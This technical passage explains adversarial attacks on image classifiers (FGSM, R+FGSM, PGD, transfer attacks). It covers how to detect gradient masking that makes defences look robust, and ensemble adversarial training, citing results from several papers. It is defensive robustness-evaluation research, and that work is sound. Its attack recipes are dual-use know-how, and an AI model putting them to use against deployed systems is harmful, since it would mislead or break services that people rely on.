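Most of the gain came from replacing cross-entropy with a margin. The guiding term lowered accuracy by another 0.65 points at 100 steps and didn't help at 10. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the guiding term should matter more for a single step, because a single step depends entirely on its first direction. But their evidence comes from training with the guided step, not from attacking fixed models with it. A margin on probabilities also brings back the vanishing gradient, because probabilities barely change when the model is very confident. For a single-step test, a margin on the logits is the safer addition to cross-entropy.

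### The norm

Some robustness claims limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, instead of the change to each pixel. The best step for a linear loss is then different. The gain is the dot product g·δ, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂. It reaches that maximum when δ points the same way as g, so the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM is

x_adv = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. For g = (3, −4, 0), the two steps are:

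| Limit | Step | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε(1, −1, 0) | 7ε |
| ℓ2 | ε(0.6, −0.8, 0) | 5ε |

The ℓ∞ step's larger gain doesn't make it the better attack, because ε limits the largest entry of the step in the ℓ∞ row and its Euclidean length in the ℓ2 row. Each step is the best one under its own limit. The sign step has Euclidean length 1.41ε, and shortening it to ε reduces its gain to 4.95ε, slightly less than the ℓ2 step's. Stretching the ℓ2 step until its largest entry is ε raises its gain to 6.25ε, still less than the sign step's.

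The difference in scale between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms grows with the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a sign step with ε = 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 8/255 would be about 55 times shorter and have almost no effect.

Kurakin and colleagues may have run into this problem when they trained with the ℓ2 step, using the same values of ε as for FGSM, 2 to 16 pixel levels. If they applied the formula as printed, a step of length 16 would have changed a typical value in a 299 × 299 colour image by only 0.03 levels. The resulting model's accuracy was 76.8% on clean images, the same as without adversarial training, and only 22.5% under Step-LL at ε = 16.

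A random start also works under an ℓ2 limit. The attack takes a step of length α in a random direction, then one of length ε − α along the gradient, so the combined perturbation can't be longer than ε. In high dimensions the two steps are almost perpendicular, so at α = ε/2 the perturbation's length is only about 0.71ε. A longer gradient step allows the attack to use the full ε, with the combined perturbation scaled back to that length if it overshoots.

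The attack has to use the same norm as the robustness claim it tests. The choice of loss seems to matter less under an ℓ2 limit, where Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the three losses.

### Restarts or more steps

Repeating FGSM gives the same image every time, so restarts are useful only for attacks with a random start. If one start fools the model on a given image with probability p, and the starts are independent, N starts fool it with probability

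1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.3 and five starts, this is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Applying the formula to a whole test set, with the average success rate as p, overstates the effect of restarts whenever p varies between images. Suppose one image has p = 0 and another has p = 0.6. The average is still 0.3, but five starts never fool the first image and fool the second with probability 0.99, so the expected share fooled is 0.49. More starts can't raise it above 0.5. Testers should therefore record which images each start fools.

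A few failed starts don't prove much about an image either. After five failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on p, the chance that a single start succeeds, is still 0.45. After 50 failures, it is about 0.06.

N restarts of R+FGSM need as many gradients as one run of PGD with N steps. Each PGD step continues from the previous one, while restarts are independent of each other. If the gradient hardly changes within the box, every restart gets nearly the same gradient signs, so extra restarts are wasted. Restarts are more useful when the gradient varies a lot within the box.

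The one-dimensional loss used earlier, 1 + δ − 0.6·tanh(5δ) with ε = 1, is an extreme case of this. Five steps of size 0.2 from the clean input end near a local peak, at a loss of 1.26. PGD with a uniformly random start and the same five steps reaches the maximum of 1.40 with probability 0.39. R+FGSM with α = 0.5 and five random starts reaches it with probability 0.97.

Published comparisons rarely give each attack exactly the same amount of compute. Tramèr and colleagues found that a random step followed by one gradient step was more effective than two gradient steps from the clean image on one ImageNet model, which was trained on Step-LL, but less effective on the other four models they tested.

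Sriramanan and colleagues compared restarts and target classes more fairly. They ran their 100-step guided attack on ten CIFAR-10 models, once with five random restarts and once with the five most likely wrong classes as targets. Accuracy was lower with the targets on all ten models, but only by 0.08 to 0.40 percentage points.

Changing the loss can lower a model's measured accuracy far more than adding restarts. Sriramanan and colleagues attacked one of their own CIFAR-10 models with ordinary 50-step PGD, using up to 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images, and accuracy fell from 53.20% to 52.10%. A single 100-step run with the guided margin loss reduced the same model's accuracy to 47.76% on the full test set, with 100 gradients per image instead of up to 50,000.

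## Comparing attacks to detect gradient masking

High accuracy under an attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is too weak. Running several attacks on the same images can often show which is true. Models trained on single-step examples are the best-studied case, because training can lower their loss either by making the model robust or by making the attack weaker.

### The degenerate minimum

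Training on FGSM examples can either make a model robust or merely weaken the attack. With x_FGSM for the FGSM version of x, Tramèr and colleagues set out the two outcomes for a flexible enough model:

- The model becomes robust. No point in the box has a high loss, so L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0.
- The attack becomes weak. Points with a high loss remain in the box, but the gradient at x doesn't lead to them, so L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

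Single-step adversarial training can minimise its loss either by making the model robust or by making the attack weak. "Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" calls the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. You can't tell from a low training loss which outcome a model has reached, and training for longer doesn't push it out of the wrong one.

Tramèr and colleagues found that single-step examples computed on adversarially trained models were easier even for undefended models to classify, so training had made the attack itself weaker. A model could also lower its loss by learning to recognise the perturbations it sees in training, but its FGSM examples would then still fool other models. Tramèr and colleagues compare the weakening of the attack to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

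The argument shows only that the degenerate minimum exists. Whether real training runs end up there is a question for experiments.

### The ImageNet comparison

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with Step-LL examples. They also trained an Inception ResNet v2 model in the same way and compared both models with undefended versions. Each attack used ε = 16/256 on 10,000 random test images, and R+Step-LL used α = ε/2. Iter-LL here took two gradient steps towards the least likely class. The table gives top-1 error rates, so a higher number means a stronger attack. The clean errors come from the full test set.

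| Model | Clean | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two-step Iter-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the undefended models, a random first step strengthens the attack, and a second gradient step strengthens it more. An undefended Inception v4 showed the same order, with errors of 60.2% for the plain single-step attack, 70.5% with a random first step and 78.5% with a second gradient step. A tester should expect this order when gradients are informative.

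On the adversarially trained Inception v3, Step-LL raised the error only 4.6 percentage points above the clean error, while R+Step-LL raised it by 42.8 points. Both attacks compute one gradient and keep the perturbation within the same bound. Most of the apparent robustness to Step-LL therefore came from the weakness of the attack.

R+Step-LL also beat the two-step attack on this model, although it computes half as many gradients. With α = ε/2, both attacks take two sign steps of ε/2 and differ only in the first, where R+Step-LL picks its signs at random and Iter-LL takes them from the gradient at the clean image. Using random signs instead of that gradient raised the error rate by 6.5 points, about nine times the standard error for samples of this size. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the model's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

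The adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 is a less extreme case. Adding the random step to Step-LL raised its error by 16.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the undefended version, so Step-LL alone was missing many adversarial examples. But the two-step attack still beat R+Step-LL, so the gradient at the clean image gave a better first step than random signs. A tester who checked only whether R+Step-LL beat the two-step attack would have missed the masking in this model.

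More steps can overcome the bad start. The longer iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained Inception v3 to 1.5% accuracy. An attack with a few gradient steps can therefore be weaker than R+Step-LL, even on a model that misclassifies almost every input after many steps.

A model can still be vulnerable when a multi-step attack causes more errors than a single-step one, as it normally does. After Tramèr and colleagues trained models partly on adversarial examples from other networks, the two-step attack again caused more errors than R+Step-LL. They took this as evidence of meaningful gradients, but the models' error rates under both attacks were similar to those of the first adversarially trained Inception v3.

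### Measuring how far the gradient misleads

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the linear approximation itself:

| Measurement | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximum loss that Step-LL reaches | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

In the first measurement, the paper's phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" makes sense only if Step-LL reaches 19% of the maximum loss. The paper also calls these figures approximation ratios. The phrase would normally mean that Step-LL reaches at least 81% of the maximum, but then the fall to 7% would mean that adversarial training had brought Step-LL closer to the maximum, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The maximum was estimated with an iterative attack on 1,000 images, so the true shares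 may be lower.

Even on the undefended model, Step-LL reached less than a fifth of the maximum loss, yet it fooled the model on most images. The loss can keep rising long after the model first misclassifies an image, so a low share doesn't mean that the attack fails. The drop in the share from 19% to 7% is more informative than either number alone. For Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%.

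The cosine is 1 if two perturbations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. If both perturbations moved every colour value by exactly ε, a cosine of 0.13 would mean that their signs agreed on 56.5% of the values, and 0.02 would mean 51%. In the adversarially trained model, the single step was therefore almost unrelated to the direction of the successful attack. The gradient norm was higher, so a flat loss wasn't the cause.

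These averages don't show how much the gradient's usefulness to an attacker varies between images. For 500 correctly classified images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were aligned with the gradient and fooled the model. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, at budgets of 10 and 16 pixel levels, they found no such perturbations for about 80% of the images, but at least 90 for most of the others.

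### Warning signs that an iterative attack is failing

An iterative attack can fail too, and other comparisons are needed to notice it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They list five signs of the problem:

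1. Single-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack can do everything a single step can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a poor local optimum.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker has all the information that a black-box attacker has, and more.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They suggest trying 100,000 or more points in the box.
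5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should also raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the study, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, which blocks ordinary gradients. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model, which was a sign of gradient masking. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation in the gradient computation, accuracy fell to 30%.

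These signs don't detect the degenerate minimum if the tester runs a good iterative attack. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, trained a CIFAR-10 model on FGSM with ε = 16/255. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 77.0% under FGSM, 0% under 25-step PGD and 1.0% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs. PGD beat FGSM and SPSA, so the first two signs were absent, but PGD had already shown that the model wasn't robust. The five signs test whether the iterative attack can be trusted, while comparing FGSM with R+FGSM tests whether the gradient at the clean image can be.

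### Running the comparison

A useful comparison runs the following attacks on the same images, with the same ε and, where possible, the same loss:

| Attack | Reasonable settings | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Many draws, both ±ε signs and uniform values | 0 |
| FGSM | One step of ε | 1 |
| R+FGSM | α = ε/6 and α = ε/2 | 1 for each α |
| Few-step PGD | Two steps of ε/2, no random start | 2 |
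| Many-step PGD | 100 small steps, five random starts | 500 |
| Gradient-free | SPSA or Square Attack, thousands of queries | 0 |

Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss. Few-step PGD should start from the clean image in this comparison, because a random start, like the one in R+FGSM, would move it out of the region where the gradient is misleading. PGD could then succeed against a model whose gradient masking R+FGSM is meant to detect.

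The tester can then compare the accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM is far below FGSM, by more than on an undefended model | The gradient at the clean image misleads | Disregard the FGSM result |
| R+FGSM is below two-step PGD | That gradient is worse than random signs | Rely on attacks with many steps |
| FGSM or R+FGSM is below many-step PGD | PGD is stuck or badly configured | Try smaller steps, more steps and more restarts |
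| Noise or the gradient-free attack is below many-step PGD | The gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy | Check the gradient code, change the loss, average several gradients |
| Many-step PGD is lowest, and all accuracies fall as ε grows | No sign of masking | Continue with AutoAttack and attacks designed for the defence |

The tester should keep the result for each image, because average accuracy can hide a failing attack. Suppose PGD fools the model on 400 of 1,000 images and Square Attack fools it on 350, which is the expected order. If Square Attack succeeds on 80 images where PGD failed, then PGD is missing adversarial examples that exist, and the model's accuracy under attack is at most 52%, not 60%.

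Small reversals can be due to chance. If b images fool the model only under the first attack and c only under the second, a difference between b and c of less than about 2√(b + c) is weak evidence that either attack is better on average. One of Gomes's PGD-trained models had 38.0% accuracy under PGD and 36.0% under SPSA, but this possible sign of gradient masking may come from only two images. All of the SPSA accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that Gomes ran SPSA on about 100 images.

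PGD can be checked at two large values of ε where the limit on worst-case accuracy is known. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, so its worst-case accuracy can't exceed the share of images in one class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With ε = 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so worst-case accuracy is 0% for any model that predicts at least two different classes. If accuracy under PGD is above these limits, PGD is failing to find the worst perturbations.

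Smaller budgets are also worth checking. FGSM uses the same direction for every ε, so a curve of loss against ε needs only one gradient per image and one forward pass per budget. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) plots this curve for two CIFAR-10 models. The average loss rose steadily with ε for the PGD-trained model but not for the FGSM-trained one.

The distance between the logits for FGSM and R+FGSM versions of the same images stayed relatively small throughout PGD training. In FGSM training, it was small at first, then grew after about 8,000 iterations, when gradient masking began. Tracking this distance takes little compute and can reveal masking that appears suddenly during training.

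### Ordinary models can look masked

R+FGSM causes more errors than FGSM on many undefended models, so a gain from the random step is weak evidence of gradient masking without a baseline. The best baseline is an undefended model with the same architecture. On the ImageNet models, the random step raised the error rate by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points without adversarial training and by 16.1 to 38.2 points with it.

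The results on MNIST are less tidy. Tramèr and colleagues trained five architectures with and without FGSM examples at ε = 0.3. The table gives the error under each attack and the share of the maximum loss that FGSM reached:

| Architecture | Undefended: FGSM | Undefended: R+FGSM | FGSM-trained: FGSM | FGSM-trained: R+FGSM | Share of maximum loss, undefended → trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 17% → 0% |
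| B | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 25% → 8% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 23% → 1% |
| C | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 25% → 0% |
| D | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 49% → 16% |

The random step changed the error of the undefended models by at most 5 points, and on one it made the attack slightly weaker. It raised the error of four of the five FGSM-trained models by at least 12.6 points. The exception was architecture B, which randomly drops part of the input during training. Tramèr and colleagues think this dropout makes the training examples more varied and so limits the masking. But FGSM reached only 8% of the maximum loss on that model, down from 25%, so the lack of a gain from R+FGSM doesn't show that the model is free of gradient masking.

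A gap between FGSM and PGD does not prove that a defence masks gradients. A ResNet-18 that Gomes trained without any defence kept 43.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under both PGD and SPSA. FGSM is too weak to meet Gomes's expectation that all white-box attacks would beat SPSA on models without masking, so the fair comparison is between SPSA and the strongest gradient attack.

Masking can also occur in models without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two ordinary classifiers trained on voting data and traced them to rounding in very confident models. On another network, the success of an iterative attack didn't rise steadily with ε. A modified DLR loss fixed the problem, so in such cases a tester should change the loss before attributing the result to a defence.

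### Defences that pass and still mask gradients

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case, but some researchers have used the absence of the signs as proof that a defence is sound. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, cites PGD always beating FGSM as part of its evidence that the defence doesn't mask gradients.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, with and without this noise. They attacked each model with 10-step PGD and five restarts, first in the ordinary way and then with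 the gradient averaged over 25 draws of the noise, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

| Model | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD-10 | PGD-10 with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
| With PNI on the weights | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Ordinary PGD is stronger than ordinary FGSM, as expected, and the noise seems to add almost 10 points of robustness against these attacks. When the attack averages the gradients, the gain disappears and the noisy model is 6.4 points less robust than the plain one.

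Averaging works because it reduces the noise that hides the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose an entry has a mean of 0.2 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time. This requires 25 gradients per step, or 1,250 per image for ten steps and five restarts.

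Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy models, including some based on a vision transformer. Under PGD with EOT, every model was less accurate than its noise-free baseline. Under FGSM with EOT, seven were more accurate than the baseline, so a tester who averaged the gradients but took only one step would still have concluded that the noise helped those seven.

A defence with no randomness at test time can pass too. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019) trains on perturbations that push the features of a whole batch away from those of the clean images. In Gomes's tests at ε = 8/255, the model had 71.5% accuracy under FGSM, 67.5% under PGD and 67.0% under SPSA, and unbounded PGD reduced it to 0%. PGD was stronger than FGSM and nearly as strong as SPSA, so a quick comparison would have raised little suspicion, but AutoAttack reduced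 the accuracy to 39.0%.

The budget curve did hint at masking, since doubling ε to 16/255 lowered this model's accuracy under PGD by only 6 points. Nine other published defences that Gomes tested showed no signs of masking, and they lost between 26 and 34 points. The fifth sign is therefore more useful when the tester compares how fast accuracy falls with how fast it falls on similar models, instead of only checking that it falls.

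The comparison also reveals little about gradient masking in a model trained on R+FGSM or a similar attack, because the model can learn to resist R+FGSM while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST model on R+FGSM, and it resisted that attack well but not 20-step PGD.

Recent papers still use these comparisons. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tested a randomised CIFAR-10 classifier with 86.81% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 81.81% under Square Attack and to 76.63% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it should be the weaker attack when gradients are informative. PGD also found more errors when run for longer. But transferred examples suggested that stronger attacks could lower the accuracy further, and the paper doesn't present its AutoAttack result as the worst case.

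### Later diagnostic tests

No single test covers all of these failures. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, notes that no procedure yet handles deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems together. The newer tests each check a narrower point.

**Checking the gradient against the loss.** A finite-difference test moves the input slightly in both directions along a vector v and compares the change in the loss with the slope that the gradient predicts:

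[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η ≈ v · ∇ₓL(x)

*DRIFT* (2025) used this test on an ImageNet defence, with ten random directions of length 1 per image and η between 0.0001 and 0.01. The mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative and not masked.

That conclusion is too strong, because a correct gradient can still point an attack in the wrong direction. The one-dimensional loss used earlier, 1 + δ − 0.6·tanh(5δ), has a slope of −2 at the clean input. A finite difference with η = 0.01 also gives −2.0, so the test passes even though FGSM moves the wrong way. With η = 1, the full budget, the finite difference is +0.4, which reveals the problem. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an FGSM step of 4/255 has a Euclidean length of about 6.1, roughly 600 times the largest η in *DRIFT*.

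Random directions are also a problem because they are almost perpendicular to the gradient in high dimensions, so the slope along them is tiny. *DRIFT* reports a median gradient norm of 1.67, which would give a typical slope of about 0.004 for an image of that size. Unless the reported mismatch is relative to the slope, it is about as large as the slope itself. Using the gradient's own direction for v avoids this. The test is good at finding broken gradient code, but only larger steps can show whether the gradient is useful over the whole budget.

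*Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress an image before classifying it. Against one of them, the attack worked about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, which suggests that the real gradient carried little useful information. This test extends the comparison between R+Step-LL and the two-step attack, in which R+Step-LL replaces only the first gradient with random signs.

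*Keep It Real* also argues that robustness at a small budget is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at larger ones. Feature scattering is a counterexample, because PGD at ε = 8/255 missed many of its errors even though its accuracy fell to 0% with no limit on the perturbation.

**Measuring alignment.** Gomes tested several numerical measures of masking and preferred two: the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the cosine between successive PGD perturbations. At ε = 8/255, the FGSM–PGD cosine was 0.65 to 0.77 for the nine published defences without signs of masking, and 0.48 for feature scattering. It was 0.07 for the model trained with FGSM at ε = 16/255, but also 0.06 for the ordinary ResNet-18. A low cosine alone therefore doesn't distinguish masking from ordinary non-robustness, but it can flag a suspicious defence if the tester has a robust model of the same architecture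 for comparison. The paper still contains drafting notes, and most of its accuracies seem to come from about 200 images, so its numbers are better used as rough guides than as thresholds.

High alignment doesn't measure robustness either. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the loss and gradients along PGD runs and found that adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracies could have similar, smooth loss curves. The step at which the attack first succeeded distinguished the models better.

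**Planting an adversarial example.** The most direct test gives the attack a problem with a known answer. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, keep every layer of the defended network except the last and build a new two-class problem around each test image:

1. Sample points well inside the box of allowed perturbations and label them, along with the clean image, as class 0.
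2. Sample one or more points on the edge of the box and label them as class 1.
3. Train a new final layer to separate the two classes, and skip the image if it can't do so perfectly.
4. Scale the new layer's outputs to match the range of the original logits.
5. Run the original attack from the clean image and check whether it finds any class 1 point in the box.

Every edge point in the training set is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so an attack that fails has missed an example known to exist. The tester also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random search often succeeds, the problem is too easy to be a good test of the attack.

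Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. All 13 evaluations were too weak, and 11 of them failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks, which passed the test. The two weak evaluations that passed show that finding a planted example is necessary but not sufficient for a strong evaluation. The planted problem keeps the defence's internal layers but changes the decision boundary, and an attack that can find the new boundary may still miss the original one.

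## Testing a defence with examples transferred from other models

In a transfer test, the perturbations come from a different model, so a misleading gradient in the target can't weaken them. The tester attacks a source model, runs the resulting images through the target, and compares the target's error on them with its error under a white-box attack. A defence that does worse on the transferred images is probably masking its gradients.

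### Running the test

The steps are:

1. Choose several source models trained for the same task, with different architectures.
2. Compute adversarial examples on each source, using the ε of the robustness claim.
3. Classify those images with the target and record the result for each one.
4. Run the same attack on the target's own gradient and compare the errors.

If transferred examples cause more errors than the white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that gradient masking breaks the attacker's optimiser but barely moves the boundaries between classes, so the defended model can still misclassify examples computed on a model with similar boundaries.

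Tramèr and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet with Step-LL at ε = 16/256. The table gives top-1 error rates, with the most damaging source for each target:

| Target | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Transferred Step-LL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | Inception v4 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | Inception v4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | Inception v3 and v4 (tied) |
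| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | Inception v4 |

The white-box attack was much stronger than the transferred attack on the undefended models, as expected, but weaker on the adversarially trained ones. For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the white-box attack added 4.6 points to the clean error, while the transferred attack added 14.3.

A source that works badly against undefended models can still work well against a defended one. Inception v4 had an error rate of 31.1% on examples from the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% on examples from the undefended version. But the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 35.9% on examples from the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, almost as high as its error rate on examples from the best undefended source.

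Using several source models matters more than avoiding the target's architecture. Tramèr and colleagues say that attacks on adversarially trained models transfer better from a different architecture, but the evidence for this is thin. Inception v4 was a better source than the same-architecture model by only 0.7 points on one target and 0.4 on the other. Inception ResNet v2 was a worse source than the undefended Inception v3 for attacking the adversarially trained Inception v3.

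The MNIST results mostly follow the same pattern. Transferred FGSM examples caused more errors than white-box FGSM on four of the five FGSM-trained models. The gap was clearest on architecture C, where the error was 3.7% in the white-box test and 29.3% on examples from architecture B. The exception was architecture B, where the error was 11.6% in the white-box test and 8.9% on transferred examples. FGSM still reached only a small share of the maximum loss on that model, so the transfer test can miss gradient masking. The test can also give a slight false positive. On the undefended version of B, the error was 85.0% under white-box FGSM and 85.9% on examples from architecture D.

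### Why R+FGSM is the wrong attack to transfer

The random step that strengthens a white-box attack weakens a transferred one. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with R+Step-LL at α = ε/2. With Inception v4 as the source, the errors were:

| Target | Step-LL | R+Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 43.8% | 42.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 36.3% | 31.4% |
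| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 38.0% | 36.2% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 31.0% | 26.8% |

Adding the random step lowered the error for all 20 pairs of different models in the experiment. When both models were undefended, the error fell by only 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. On the adversarially trained targets, the random step removed more than a third of the increase over the clean error that examples from Inception v4 had caused.

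A likely reason is that the attack uses half its budget on noise, which shortens the perturbation to about 0.71 of Step-LL's Euclidean length. On the source model, a better gradient makes up for the shorter perturbation. The target model's loss curves in different places, so the better gradient helps less there.

R+Step-LL also hides gradient masking if a tester uses it for both the white-box and the transferred attack. Its white-box version caused more errors than its transferred version on all five ImageNet models, including the two that mask their gradients. The high white-box error would still show that the models aren't robust, but the tester couldn't detect masking by comparing the two error rates. FGSM or Step-LL is the better single-step choice, and FGSM transferred best among the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

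An attacker can use R+FGSM against a model whose parameters are secret if the model returns its confidence in each class, not only a label. The attacker shifts the image randomly, estimates the gradient there by making many small changes to the shifted image and recording how the confidences change, and then takes the R+FGSM step. Estimating the gradient this way needs many queries.

### Ensemble adversarial training

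Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to take some of the training examples from models that the defender doesn't update. Ensemble adversarial training works like this:

1. Collect one or more pre-trained models and keep their parameters fixed.
2. For each batch, pick a source at random from the fixed models and the model in training.
3. Replace half the images in the batch with Step-LL examples computed on that source.
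4. Update the model in training on the mixed batch, and leave the fixed models alone.

The model in training doesn't affect the examples from the fixed models, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly. It still supplies some of its own training examples, so the incentive to mask gradients weakens but doesn't disappear.

The ImageNet experiments produced three models. The first Inception v3 (ens3) had three sources: itself, an undefended Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. The second (ens4) added an undefended Inception ResNet v2. The third model was an Inception ResNet v2 that trained alongside fixed copies of both Inception architectures. To test them, Tramèr and colleagues used three other networks as sources, separately and together, with five attacks each. The last column gives the worst error over these 20 transferred attacks:

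| Model | Clean | White-box Step-LL | Worst transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
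| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The worst transferred error fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3 and from 34.5% to 27.0% for Inception ResNet v2, while clean accuracy dropped slightly. Adding a fourth source reduced the transferred error by only another 0.6 points and greatly increased the white-box error, because the model's own share of the adversarial examples fell from a third to a quarter. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model during training, not from the variety of sources.

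Two of the three new models still did slightly worse on transferred examples than on white-box Step-LL. This comparison is unfair to them because the transferred result is the worst of 20 attacks, while the white-box result comes from a single attack. More direct measurements suggest that masking was reduced but not eliminated. Step-LL reached 13% of the estimated maximum loss on ens3 and 18% on ens4, compared with 7% after ordinary adversarial training and 19% with no defence. Robustness improved only against black-box attacks, since white-box R+Step-LL still succeeded.

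The method can save computation because the defender can compute the fixed models' gradients once for the whole training set and reuse them. With n sources, only about one batch in n then needs a fresh attack. Tramèr and colleagues didn't do this and had to use smaller batches to fit all the models in memory. Training took 280 passes through the data for each Inception v3, compared with 187 for the earlier adversarially trained one.

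They also offer a theoretical argument. For a model trained only on examples from k fixed attacks, the error on a new attack is, with high probability, at most

error on the training attacks + discrepancy + terms that shrink as the training set grows

The discrepancy measures how different the new attack is from the old ones. For each of the k training attacks, it takes the two models in the class whose rate of agreement changes most between that attack's examples and the new attack's, and it averages these changes. Large networks are flexible enough that some pair could agree on nearly all of one set and disagree on nearly all of the other. The discrepancy could then be close to 1, and the bound would give no useful guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues relied on experiments for ImageNet.

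On MNIST, ensemble training with three fixed models cut architecture C's highest error on transferred examples from 29.3% to 14.5%. For architecture D, where this error started at 32.5%, training with one fixed model raised it to 38.6%, and training with three lowered it only to 29.8%.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The first large outside test was a competition that Google Brain organised in 2017. Teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence, on 1,000 development images and then on 5,000 secret ones. The perturbation budget varied between 4 and 16 pixel levels. A defence's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

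The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 submissions in the first development round, with a score of 95.3%. The runner-up scored 89.9%. The organisers had deliberately chosen easy images, on which the model's clean accuracy was 97.9%, so its score isn't comparable with the 27.0% error above.

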